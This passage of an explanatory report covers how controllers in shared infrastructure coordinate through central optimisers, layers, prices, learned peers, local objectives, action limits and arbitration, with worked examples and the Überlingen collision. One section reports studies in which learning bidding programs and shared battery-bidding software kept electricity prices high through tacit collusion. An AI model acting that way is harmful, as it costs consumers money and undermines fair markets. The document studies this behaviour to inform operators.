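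The smaller step works because the new joint plan is the average of *M* plans, each of which changes only one controller's actions and has a total penalty no higher than the old plan's. If the penalty is convex (bowl-shaped), the penalty of the average plan can't exceed the average of the penalties, so the total never rises. The operator can therefore stop the exchanges when time runs out and still have a usable plan. Being able to stop early matters because distributed methods typically need several rounds of communication at every time step, and in theory infinitely many, as Belgioioso, Liao-McPherson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stability and Robustness of Distributed Suboptimal Model Predictive Control*.

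The guarantee holds under conditions that real infrastructure may not meet. The models must be linear and accurate, and the effects of one system on another must die away. Each controller's limits must also be convex, meaning any mixture of two permitted actions is permitted too. A pump that can only be on or off breaks this condition because it can't run halfway.

Venkat and colleagues present their method as attractive for networks with several owners, since each owner keeps its own controller. But every controller has to know how its actions affect the others' objectives. A power company would have to reveal what an hour of blackout costs it, and the water agency would have to agree on how much weight that cost receives. Both are hard to negotiate, even if the method needs less data than central control.

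Shared limits cause further trouble. Suppose a city and a group of farms take water from one pipe that can carry 10 units. The city's benefit from *x* units is 20*x* − *x*², and the farms' benefit from *y* units is 12*y* − *y*². Both controllers maximise the total benefit, and each starts with 5 units. Both the city and the farms would benefit from more water, but neither can take more while the other still takes 5. So neither controller changes its amount, and the total benefit stays at 75 + 35 = 110.

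The best plan gives the city 7 and the farms 3, for a total of 91 + 27 = 118. To reach it, the farms must give up water while the city takes more, and neither controller can find that change by adjusting only its own draw. Venkat and colleagues acknowledge that their method can stop short of the best plan when the controllers' limits are linked. Layers and prices can both avoid this problem.

### Layers that pass limits and signals

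In a layered structure, a coordinator divides a large problem into smaller ones, one for each controller, and adjusts these smaller problems until their solutions are consistent. The GridWise Architecture Council's *A Practical Introduction to Common Grid Architecture Techniques* (2024) describes two ways to do this. The coordinator sends signals that resemble allocations of a resource in primal decomposition, and prices in dual decomposition.

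The coordinator can solve the shared-pipe problem by setting allocations. It starts by giving each user 5 units, and each reports how much it would gain from slightly more. The gain per extra unit is 20 − 2*x*, or 10, for the city and 12 − 2*y*, or 2, for the farms. The coordinator moves water towards the city until the two gains are equal. This happens when the city gets 7 units and the farms get 3, where both gains are 6. The allocations add up to 10 at every stage, so an operator could stop early without overloading the pipe. The coordinator doesn't need either user's full benefit formula.

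Laminar coordination repeats this arrangement at every tier of a power grid. Its main proponent, Taft, proposed it in 2013 while working at Cisco, which makes network equipment. In *Laminar Control for Distributed Generation and Microgrid Integration*, he explains that each coordinator in the middle solves its own part of the problem for the tier above and divides that part among the controllers below. The city in the example could split its 7 units among its districts in the same way, using local information that the valley's coordinator never receives.

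The data on each link stays small because signals pass only between neighbouring tiers. Suppose a grid has a million home batteries and each coordinator looks after 100 units in the tier below. Three tiers of coordinators are enough, since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million, and each coordinator exchanges signals with at most 101 others. A central optimiser would need readings from all million batteries.

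However, a layered structure can be slow. If each of three tiers needs ten rounds to settle and waits each round for the tier below, one decision at the top can take 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rounds at the bottom. The upper tiers would have to act less often than the lower ones or accept approximate answers.

When a section of the grid loses contact with its coordinator, Taft's plan is more useful than repeating the last command. The section runs as a small separate system, using its own criteria and measurements, or joins another coordinator if it can reach one. After a storm, a town with solar panels and batteries could keep supplying its own homes, then reconnect through whichever line came back first.

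Taft also allows for "selfish" optimisation, in which each section keeps its own goals and limits. This makes layers easier for separate owners to accept. With layers, a regional operator's orders to a home battery have to go through the local operator, which prevents tier bypasses. Taft (2015) criticises present-day grid coordination for having no formal basis in *Grid Architecture as a Means to Understand the Interactions of Power Systems*.

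Laminar coordination is a design proposal, and neither Taft's paper nor the council's guide reports results from a working grid. The design suits power grids because they already have tiers. The river valley's organisations aren't arranged that way. A water agency doesn't report to a power company, and neither reports to the fire service. Before using layers across all of them, the owners or a government would have to create a coordinator at the top and decide whom it answers to.

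### Prices

A price can divide the pipe's capacity without any allocations. If water costs *p* per unit, the city's net benefit is 20*x* − *x*² − *px*, which is highest at

*x* = (20 − *p*)/2

In the same way, the farms do best by taking

*y* = (12 − *p*)/2

Total demand is therefore 16 − *p*. It equals the pipe's capacity of 10 when the price is 6. The city then takes 7 units and the farms take 3, which is the best plan. Each user responds only to the price and doesn't need to know that the other exists.

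The coordinator may not have these formulas, in which case it has to find the right price by trial. The usual rule is to raise the price when demand exceeds capacity and lower it when demand falls short. Suppose the coordinator changes the price by 0.5 times the excess demand. At a price of 0, demand is 16, which is 6 more than capacity, so the price rises to 3. The next prices are 4.5 and 5.25, and later ones approach 6.

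With a multiplier of 2.5, the same rule fails. Starting at 5, close to the right price, the next prices are 7.5, 3.75, 9.38 and 0.94. To see why, let *a* be the multiplier. Excess demand is 6 − *p*, so each adjustment changes the price's distance from 6 by a factor of

1 − *a*

This is 0.5 for the slow rule and −1.5 for the fast one. The price settles only if *a* lies between 0 and 2. The limit on controllers correcting one water level has the same form. The safe multiplier depends on how strongly the users respond, so an operator would have to recheck it when new users join.

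Even the slow rule passes through unsafe prices, such as 3, at which users would demand 13 units from a pipe that can carry 10. The coordinator should therefore settle the price through messages before anyone opens a valve. Electricity markets shorten this process by collecting bids in advance. Each owner submits the quantities it would supply at various prices, and the market operator calculates the outcome in one step.

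A price also reflects only the needs that somebody represents in the market. A fire crew won't bid for water during a fire, so the operator might reserve 2 units for hydrants. With 8 units left, the price has to rise from 6 to 8, and the users take 6 and 2. If a broken link leaves the users with the old price, they will keep taking 10 units between them, including the crew's reserve. The reserve therefore also needs a valve or a fixed limit at the pipe.

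Separate owners often find prices easier to accept than central control because prices let them keep their goals private and decide for themselves. But the calculation above assumes that nobody tries to influence the price, which a large buyer or seller can do alone. If the city knows how the farms respond to prices, it can reduce its demand to make water cheaper. It does best by buying about 4.7 units, at a price of about 1.3. The city's net benefit then rises from 49 to 65, but the total benefit for both users falls from 118 to 107, which is less than they would get by splitting the pipe equally.

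### Bidding programs that keep prices high

Competitors can also keep prices high together without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion. Learning programs may arrive at it by trial and error. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated a market with seven locations and four power generators, each controlled by a learning program. Each program could observe its own output, its own profit and the price at every location, but not its rivals' bids.

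High profits don't prove collusion, because a generator can profit from a congested line or a shortage. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore ran three other tests. They switched one generator to a strategy that maximised its immediate profit, to see whether its rivals punished it with low bids and later returned to high ones. They retrained the bidding programs with little memory and little weight on future profit, which should make collusion harder to learn. They also checked whether a generator that undercut the others would gain at first but lose once they responded.

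In some cases the programs kept prices above the competitive level and showed signs of collusion, although nobody had told them to. In other cases profits were high but the evidence didn't necessarily point to collusion. The researchers had adapted their market from one that others designed to allow strong collusion. The experiment therefore shows that learning programs can collude in an electricity market, but not how often they would.

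In Australia's electricity market, software bids for large batteries every five minutes. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) found that two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known. Many of these batteries belong to competing companies. If one supplier's software bids for several of them, it could hold back one company's battery to keep prices high for another's.

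To test this, Eschenbaum estimated what each battery's stored energy was worth for later use. He then changed one battery's bid at a time to offer electricity it had been holding back, and recalculated the market's result. Batteries repeatedly gave up profitable sales in the evening peak when those sales would have reduced the profits of rivals' batteries on the same software. On a scale from 0, where those rivals' profits have no effect on a battery's bids, to 1, where they count fully, the estimate was close to 1.

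The effect appeared only where one supplier's software ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Above about 70%, too few separate owners remained for the test to work. Eschenbaum also compared the real groups with 500 artificial groups of similar batteries that used different software, and none of the artificial groups explained the bids as well as the real ones did.

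Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year. The estimate is based on changing one bid and holding the others fixed, so it leaves out competitors' reactions. There was no sign of the effect in the market for frequency services, where the same batteries also bid. The evidence for the behaviour comes from bids and market results, which can't show whether anyone designed the software to protect rival customers' profits.

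The AER's *Wholesale electricity markets performance report* (2026) finds no sustained market power across Australia's national market, but warns that automation and battery bidding make companies' conduct harder to assess. This doesn't contradict Eschenbaum, because the effect described there is limited to certain hours and to places where one supplier is dominant. The AEMC, which makes the market's rules, lists benefits of bidding software, including faster and cheaper decisions and easier entry for new generators.

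More information can both help and harm. In July 2025, a new rule made public how much energy the batteries in each region were holding. Eschenbaum found that batteries then responded better to shortages, but bids from the same supplier's software also moved together more closely. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* quotes a similar concern from the AEMC, which attributes the growing risk of collusion partly to information that could reveal competitors' strategies.

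An operator that coordinates controllers through prices should therefore record who supplies each owner's bidding software, because a list of owners alone would not have shown this concentration. The 30% threshold comes from one market and may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reasonable point to start looking more closely.

### Peers that learn from each other

Peers can also learn to coordinate. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. In decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning, several controllers learn this way at the same time in a shared environment. Each uses its own readings and messages from a few neighbours, without a central trainer.

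*Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) explains the method with traffic lights. The controller at each junction measures the local queues and learns when to change the lights. Occasionally it sends its neighbours the parameters of its learned model, the numbers that determine how it responds, instead of its raw data. It might then average its neighbours' parameters with its own and resume learning from the traffic.

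Ding and Pournaras argue that this structure suits critical infrastructure. It can grow to many controllers without overloading a central one, and owners can keep sensitive data to themselves. If one junction or link fails, the others can keep working with the information they still have. The controllers also adapt to each other, so when an accident closes a road, those nearby can learn to handle the diverted traffic.

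Their work is a position paper and reports no experiments. It identifies two problems that researchers need to solve before the method is practical. One is credit assignment, which means working out how much each controller's action contributed to the overall result. The other is communication, since controllers have to learn what to send, when and to whom over links that may be slow or broken.

Exchanging parameters is also useful in fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. Two traffic lights can average their models because both take the same kind of readings and choose between the same kind of actions. A dam and a battery have different readings and actions, so averaging their parameters would be meaningless, and they would have to exchange forecasts or planned actions instead. The method therefore looks more promising for thousands of similar devices than for one system from each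 of four domains.

Most research on groups of learning controllers uses central training instead, in which one program trains all the controllers together and each then acts alone on its local readings. As Ding and Pournaras acknowledge, a central trainer can observe every controller's situation, action and reward. It can also estimate what would have happened if one controller had acted differently, which makes credit assignment much easier.

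Central training also lets engineers train controllers in a simulator, where bad decisions do no harm, and test the finished controllers as a group before connecting them to real equipment. Controllers that keep learning after installation may later behave differently from how they did in testing. Each one also changes the conditions the others learn from. Ding and Pournaras suggest smaller updates and a temporary switch to cautious behaviour when learning or communication becomes unreliable, but they don't test either measure.

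Part of the argument against centralisation applies less to training than to control. The whole system may fail if a central controller does, but controllers already in place can keep working without updates if a central trainer fails. The stronger objection to central training is that owners may refuse to pool the data it needs, and the controllers it produces may become outdated as conditions change. Until someone tests decentralised learning on realistic infrastructure, central training in a simulator is the safer choice wherever owners can agree on a shared model.

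### Matching the structure to the conditions

An operator can combine these structures. A water agency that owns several dams on one river could use a central optimiser for them, buy electricity for its pumps at market prices, and exchange planned releases with the grid operator as a peer. The exchange would be safest if the agency and the grid operator also agreed on a shared objective for the turbines they both control.

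Some actions happen too fast for any of these methods to coordinate. The voltage dips that disconnected Virginia's data centres, for example, were too brief to allow rounds of messages or a new price. The owners can coordinate such responses only by agreeing on the settings in advance.

| Structure | Data needed | Speed | If a link fails | Acceptance by separate owners | Suitable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
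| Central optimiser | Every owner's measurements, limits and goals | One calculation per step, which grows with the network | Sites follow their last plan briefly, then need a fallback mode | Low | One owner, strong coupling and reliable links |
| Layers | Small signals between neighbouring tiers | Several rounds per tier | A cut-off section runs on its own criteria | Moderate if a hierarchy exists | Many devices in a network that already has tiers |
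| Prices | Bids, or demand at each price | Several rounds, or one calculation with advance bids | Users act on an old price, so a physical limit is necessary | Often high | One measurable supply, with no dominant owner or software supplier |
| Peers with a shared objective | Plans, and a model of effects on the others' goals | One or more rounds per step | Controllers rely on old plans | Moderate, if owners can agree on the objective | A few strongly coupled systems with good models |
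| Peers that learn | Local readings and neighbours' messages | Quick local decisions after long training | Neighbours continue with less information | Potentially high, but untested | Many similar devices, after tests in simulation |

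## Setting each system's goal and limits

Whichever structure an operator chooses, each controller needs a local objective and limits on what it can do. A good local objective, like the one power grids already have, lets a controller serve the whole system using only its own readings.

### A local objective that works

On a large grid, separate organisations each balance supply and demand in their own area, and metered lines carry electricity between the areas. In each area, automatic generation control tries to keep one number, the area control error (ACE), close to zero. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) gives the formula. Leaving out small corrections for meter errors and clock time, it is

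ACE = Δ*N* − 10*B* × Δ*F*

Here Δ*N* is the net flow of power out of the area minus the scheduled flow, in megawatts, and Δ*F* is the grid's frequency minus its target, in hertz. The frequency bias *B* is how much the area should change its output to support the rest of the grid, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz. It is negative because output should rise when the frequency falls. The factor of 10 converts *B* to megawatts per hertz.

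In NERC's example, an area with a bias of −50 is buying 300 MW but is actually taking in 310, so Δ*N* is −10. The frequency is 60.01 hertz, slightly high. The ACE is

−10 − 10 × (−50) × 0.01 = −10 + 5 = −5 MW

The area should therefore be generating 5 MW more.

The formula separates an area's own imbalance from its neighbours'. Suppose two areas each have a bias of −50, and the equipment in each actually supplies an extra 50 MW when the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz. A power station in the first area fails, removing 100 MW, and the frequency drops by 0.1 hertz. Each area then supplies 50 MW more. The second area's 50 MW flows across the border to the first, so the second area's ACE is 50 − 50 = 0. The first area's is −50 − 50 = −100, which matches the power it lost. The second area keeps supplying extra power while the frequency is low, but only the first has to replace what was lost.

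If every area brings its own ACE to zero, the frequency must also be on target, without a central optimiser. One area's unplanned outflow is another's inflow, so when we add the ACEs of all the areas, the Δ*N* terms cancel and only the frequency terms remain.

The bias is only an estimate of how the area's equipment responds. If the second area had set its bias at −40, its ACE would have been +10, and its controller would have cut generation by 10 MW while the grid was still short of power. NERC cites early research that found it better to set the bias too large than too small.

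Correcting an area's ACE can push the grid's frequency further from its target. In NERC's example, the area is short of power while the grid has slightly too much, so the shortage is helping to bring the frequency down toward the target. The US standard approved in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Reliability Standard* therefore adds a frequency component to its measure of an area's ACE.

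Two areas can also waste effort by correcting in opposite directions. If one is 100 MW short and its neighbour has 80 MW too much, the first pays power stations to produce more while the second pays others to produce less. ENTSO-E's *Imbalance Netting* describes how continental Europe avoids this. Each grid company tells a shared program how much automatic reserve it needs, and the program sends back a correction to the error that the company's controller is trying to remove. In this case, the program would let the 80 MW flow across the border, so the first area would need only 20 MW more. Each area keeps its own controller, and the program adjusts only the controller's goal. *Update on Balancing Platforms* (2026) puts the economic surplus from imbalance netting at about €301 million in 2025.

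Neither the formula nor the netting ensures that an area uses its cheapest power station, and ACE has no term for the load on a particular line. Operators need other programs to manage cost and line loads.

### Working out each controller's contribution

ACE depends on the frequency being the same across the whole grid once it has steadied, and on meters at an area's borders showing how much of the imbalance that area caused. A river valley has no equivalent readings. If a town floods after two dams and a pumping station have all changed their settings, no meter shows how much each contributed. This makes credit assignment harder, especially when controllers learn from a score.

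Suppose a city and a group of farms each draw 4 units from a shared water supply, for a total gain of 32. Their controllers both learn from one score, which adds this gain to the revenue of a nearby wind farm. The city's controller tries drawing 3 units, which raises the gain from the water to 35. But the wind drops and the wind farm earns 50 less, so the score falls by 47 and the controller learns not to draw less.

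A difference reward avoids this by giving each controller the total result minus what the total would have been without that controller. The wind revenue is in both totals, so it cancels. Without the city, the farms' 4 units would be worth 8 each, or 32. The city's difference reward is therefore 32 − 32 = 0 when it draws 4 units and 35 − 32 = 3 when it draws 3, whatever the wind does. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) likewise attributes the method's advantage to removing much of the noise that other controllers' actions create.

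The same reward also corrects the incentive to draw too much. If a controller draws *x* and the others draw *o*, its difference reward is

(*x* + *o*)(12 − *x* − *o*) − *o*(12 − *o*) = *x*(12 − *o* − *x*) − *xo*

The first part of the result is the controller's own gain. The second, *xo*, is the harm to the others, since each unit the controller draws lowers the value of each of their units by 1. The controller's best draw is now 6 − *o* instead of (12 − *o*)/2, so the total is 6, the best possible, however many controllers share the supply.

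The controllers still have to reach that total safely. If both are drawing 4, each calculates that it should draw 2. If both make that change at the same time, the total falls to 4, and at the next step they go back to drawing 4 each. If they move only halfway, both arrive at 3. A difference reward also doesn't determine how the water is shared. If the controllers take turns and the city moves first, the city drops to 2 and the farms stay at 4. The total gain is then 36, but the city's own gain has fallen from 16 to 12, and its managers may well refuse to use the reward.

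It also needs a lot of information, because its second term describes something that never happened. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that calculating it requires either the complete formula for the total or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and run again. The shared supply has a one-line formula, but for the valley the operator would need a model of floods, fires and power cuts together, and an agreed way to weigh them against each other.

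Someone also has to define "without this controller". For the city, the natural choice is a draw of zero. For a dam, it could mean a closed gate, an open gate or a gate left where it was. The choice doesn't change which action scores best, because the second term is the same for every action, but it can change whether the dam appears helpful or harmful in a report to its owner.

Removing a controller can also distort the result. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) considers a group of AI programs that write medical reports together. Removing one program's findings gives the final program an unfamiliar input, so the measured difference also depends on how well the final program handles that input. In the valley, a reservoir program that had always received a rain forecast might behave erratically without one, and the comparison would then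 overstate the forecast's value.

Difference rewards can also undervalue backup equipment. If either of two pumps can fill a tank, removing one changes nothing, so each gets a difference reward of zero. The calculation will value the spare pump only if it includes days when the other one fails. Averaging a controller's contribution over every possible group of the others would divide the credit between the pumps, but 20 controllers form more than a million groups. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one AI program at a time partly to avoid this computation.

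The best evidence for difference rewards in one of the four domains comes from a wildfire simulation. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft to fight a spreading fire on a 64-by-64-cell map. After each step, the simulator replayed that step without one crew's work, using the same random numbers for the fire, and credited that crew with preventing the extra burning.

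Moghaddasi scored each method by how long the cells burned, averaged over the map, so lower is better. The score was 26.6% when the whole team shared one reward and 20.9% with difference rewards, which did better in all eight pairs of training runs. Difference rewards also beat a local reward in all eight. The local reward counted the cells a crew treated on or beside the fire, a target a fire agency might choose because it is easy to measure.

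The replays need an extra simulated step for every crew, so developers often train a second model to estimate the credit instead. In Moghaddasi's test, this did no better than the shared reward. Four of the trained models predicted the team's overall result well, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Credit is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in the totals can overwhelm it. A model that predicts a total of 1,000 to within 10 is accurate to 1%, but that error is too large for measuring a contribution of 3. A vendor's accuracy on totals therefore doesn't show an operator that the controllers receive the right credit.

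### Limits on action

Even a well-chosen goal can be wrong in a particular situation, because a sensor fails or the model behind the goal leaves something out. Limits restrict what a controller can do, whatever its goal. For instance, Moghaddasi's simulator rejects an aircraft's water drop when a ground crew is within one cell, however much fire the drop would put out.

That rule is a hard bound, a limit that no command can exceed. In the shared supply, capping the city and the farms at 3 units each gives the best total of 36 without difference rewards or messages. But on a day when the farms need nothing, the city could draw 6 units and gain 36. The cap holds it to 3 units and a gain of 27, a quarter less. A bound that depended on the farms' draw would avoid this loss, but it would need a working link to the farms.

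A rate limit restricts how far a setting can move in one step. The two controllers described earlier each correct a water level by 1.2 times its deviation, so together they make it swing more and more widely. If neither can change the level by more than 4 cm per step, a 10 cm deviation falls to 2 cm, and the later swings continue but level off at about 4 cm either way. The limit also slows the response to an emergency. If a flood raises the level by 10 cm per step, the two controllers can together remove only 8 cm, so the water still rises 2 cm per step.

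Operators can also have controllers act on different timescales. After a power station fails, NERC expects automatic speed controls on the remaining generators to respond within 10 to 60 seconds. These controls only stop the frequency from falling. Automatic generation control restores it over 1 to 10 minutes, and staff then take from 10 minutes to several hours to replace the reserves. The faster stages have mostly settled by the time the slower ones act, so the slower ones are less likely to correct the same error twice. However, the frequency stays off target for minutes, even though some equipment could have restored it sooner. But NERC warns that faster responses aren't always better, since generators can interact and "bounce" in opposite directions.

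A reserved margin is capacity that controllers leave unused in normal conditions. For example, the speed controls can raise output only if some generators are running below full power. After a sudden loss of supply, NERC also requires an area to use its contingency reserves and bring its ACE back within limits by a deadline.

Idle capacity is expensive, but companies need less of it if they share. A water company on its own needs a standby pump as large as its biggest working one, so three companies whose biggest pumps supply 100 units each need 300 units of standby in total. If they connect their pipes, 100 units can cover any single failure, provided the pipes can carry the water.

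Europe's power lines give a rough idea of the cost of holding capacity back. By law, grid companies had until the end of 2025 to offer at least 70% of the physical capacity of relevant lines for trade between market zones. In 2024, companies in 13 central EU countries offered an average of 54% on the most congested lines. ACER's *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management* (2025), from the EU's agency for energy regulators, estimates that meeting the 70% rule would have been worth €580 million that year, and that companies achieved only 40% of this. The other 60% is about €350 million. Not all of that is the cost of safety, because flows within each country use some of the withheld capacity.

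### A simulated grid with more and more AI

A working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, suggests that limits on action can matter even when the goals are right. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) simulates a power grid with two types of player. Generators choose how much electricity to produce, and load aggregators, companies that manage demand for groups of customers, choose how much to use.

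Each player's payoff is its own benefit or cost, minus a large penalty for any gap between total supply and total demand. The welfare measure combines all players' benefits and costs and subtracts the same penalty once. So when one player changes its action, its payoff and the welfare measure change by the same amount. A difference reward would give the players the same incentive, so their local objectives are already good.

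At each step, the simulation disconnects some players at random and picks one player to act. If that player has a connection, it chooses an action *a* with a probability proportional to

exp(*T* × payoff of *a*)

A player with a high *T* nearly always picks its best action. With a lower *T*, it makes more poor choices, which can occasionally lead to a better outcome.

In the main test, AI-enabled players could choose any available action, while the others could choose only actions close to their current one. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting and increased the number of AI-enabled players. The best possible value of the welfare measure appeared to be about zero.

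| AI-enabled players of each type | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | A slow rise to about −15,000 |
| 3 | A faster rise to about −16,000 |
| 6, 10 or 12 | A faster rise still, but more runs then fell towards −4.5 million |
| Any, with every player limited to nearby actions | A steady level near −970,000 |

A few players with a free choice therefore did far better than none, but many put the grid at risk. The limit also had a drawback, since −970,000 is about 65 times as large a loss as −15,000, though less than a quarter of the loss at −4.5 million.

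Tapia and colleagues also tested three other advantages separately: AI-enabled players acted more often, lost their connection half as often, or had a higher *T* and so chose their best action more reliably. None produced the fall. The runs rose to a stable level each time, much as they did when every player was limited to nearby actions.

The probability rule helps explain why the wider choice of actions gave a different result. Suppose each poor action is a thousandth as likely as the best one. A player with two poor actions available makes a mistake on about 0.2% of its turns, and a player with a hundred makes one on about 9%. The increase in the RAND model would probably be smaller, because the worst actions there are also the least likely. A wider choice also allows larger mistakes. A generator that can move only 1 MW from its present output can make only a 1 MW mistake, which the next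 player can usually offset, but one that can choose any output between 0 and 100 MW might drop 50 MW in one turn.

The other players often can't repair a mistake of that size. The next one to act may be a generator when an aggregator caused the problem, or it may not be able to move far enough. Players limited to nearby actions would need many turns to fill the gap, and meanwhile another player with a free choice could make a second large mistake. The more players have a free choice, the more of the 1,000 turns carry this risk. In the researchers' first runs, every player had a free choice, and no run that had settled near −4.5 million recovered.

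By this reasoning, greater skill should make the grid safer, because a higher *T* makes poor choices rarer. But the paper doesn't establish that skill could make a free choice safe. It tested the advantages separately, so the more skilled players seem to have had only nearby actions to choose from.

This evidence is weak in several ways. RAND published the paper without formal peer review. It uses one algorithm, from a 2020 model by Wang and colleagues, and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the original results. They found a best value near zero, which the original study did not, and they say their starting conditions or parameters may have caused the difference. The simulation also has no overloaded lines or cascades.

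Although some players are labelled "AI-enabled", none of the players contains a learned model. The AI-enabled ones follow the original algorithm, and the researchers created the others by adding what is in effect a rate limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rate limits than about AI, and its results would apply equally to a conventional program with an unrestricted choice and a small chance of error.

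The paper also does not give a safe number of AI controllers. It describes the same graph as showing three AI-enabled players of each type in one passage and six in another, so the number at which trouble begins is unclear. Tapia and colleagues propose policies that include regulating the action space. An operator can use the result more immediately to plan a rollout. A trial with two or three unrestricted controllers could go very well and still be weak evidence of how twenty would behave, so the operator should start each new controller with a tight rate limit and simulate the full number before loosening it.

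## Deciding which command prevails

Good goals and limits make conflicts rarer, but two programs can still send conflicting commands for the same setting, even when each command is permitted. In the river valley, for example, the dispatch program may command a flow of 60 cubic metres per second through the dam's turbines while the reservoir program commands 20. Arbitration is the rule or process that decides which of two conflicting commands the equipment carries out.

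Without arbitration, equipment often carries out the last command it receives. In the AWS outage, an old list of addresses replaced a newer one this way.

### The steps of a decision

An arbiter, which can be a program or a person, first holds each new command instead of sending it straight to the equipment. The equipment normally keeps its current setting meanwhile.

The arbiter then checks the command against all the others in force, including old ones. For example, the reservoir program may have set its flow of 20 in the morning for the whole day. If the arbiter compared only commands that arrived in the same minute, it would miss the conflict.

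Next, it estimates what the commands would do together. *COMIX* (Giannopoulos, Spantideas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a radio network could do this with a digital twin, a simulation updated with measurements from the real network. One program looks for xApps, the network's control programs, that change the same setting or affect the same outcome. Another tries each proposed action in the twin, scores the results and sends the best action to the network. Implicit conflicts arise from links that nobody has recorded, so the system can detect them only after performance has dropped.

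The arbiter then chooses by a rule that the owners agreed on in advance, and notifies the system whose command it rejected. This notice prevents a problem that engineers call windup. Suppose a flood controller raises the outflow it requests by 1 cubic metre per second for every hour the lake stays too high, and the arbiter blocks it for eight hours. If the controller isn't notified, its request will have grown by 8 cubic metres per second when the block ends, and the river will get the whole increase at once. A controller that receives the notice can stop increasing its request.

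Finally, the arbiter records both commands, the predicted effects, the reason for the choice and the measured result. Staff can later compare the predictions with the results to check whether the arbiter's model is still accurate.

### Two orders over Überlingen

Some conflicts leave no time for estimates. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Each aircraft also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. The two units coordinate, so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. TCAS follows fixed rules, and the pilots carry out its instructions.

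BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute. The controller noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as the crew began the descent, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the order to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the instruction to descend, and the Tupolev kept descending. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

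Both crews were following their training, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. Under the Boeing operator's manual, crews were to follow TCAS. The manufacturer's own guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.

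The collision happened because the two crews used different orders of priority. Either order would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had used it. If both had put TCAS first, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If both had put the controller first, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

There are still good reasons to put TCAS first. At that height it issues an order only about 35 seconds before the closest approach, and by then the controller has usually failed to separate the aircraft. It also coordinates both crews, whereas the controller had instructed only one. In October 2002, BFU recommended that the international rules give TCAS priority. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, also ranked TCAS above everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to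 FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

The controller didn't know that TCAS had given contrary orders. The Boeing's crew reported its descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, while the controller was handling another flight at a different screen. BFU later recommended that TCAS send its orders to controllers automatically.

A similar conflict had occurred over Japan 17 months earlier. A Boeing 747 followed a controller's order to descend, contrary to its TCAS instruction, while the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS instructed. The crews avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. According to the FAA, Japan sent its recommendations to the international aviation body a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

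Experienced crews can still make this mistake. SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011* describes a crew that abandoned a TCAS climb because a controller told them to descend. Their aircraft passed an airliner with 50 feet of vertical and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. Investigators found no explanation. Infrastructure operators should therefore rehearse their order of priority as well as write it down.

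### Simple rules and where they fail

A fixed priority suits emergencies because staff can learn it beforehand and apply it at once. But it blocks the lower-ranked system even when that system's command would do no harm. If the reservoir program always outranks dispatch, the turbines will stay at 20 even when the lake is full and the grid is short of power.

A safety veto blocks only commands that would break a stated limit. Dispatch could then choose any flow that keeps the river within its banks. The veto fails when every option breaks some limit. In an extreme flood, holding water back could send it over the dam, while releasing it could flood the town. If each program vetoes the other's command, the gate stays where it is, which may be the worst choice. The owners therefore need to rank the limits too.

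Taking turns works when users can store what they receive. The city and the farms could each have the whole pipe for 12 hours a day and fill their own tanks. But if a fire starts in the city during the farms' turn, the water still goes to the farms when it should go to the city.

If dispatch requests 60 and the other program requests 20, a compromise would set the turbines to 40, which may serve both programs well enough on an ordinary evening. Compromise does not work for a power line, which is either on or off. It also rewards exaggeration, because dispatch could get the 60 it needs by requesting 100.

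Even when a middle value is possible, it can be worse than both extremes. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) simulated two xApps that requested different transmitter powers, one to save energy and the other to raise data speeds. The network's total speed dipped at about 70 to 80% of the way between the two requests, where interference between cells was most harmful, and partly recovered at full power.

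### Choosing with a digital twin

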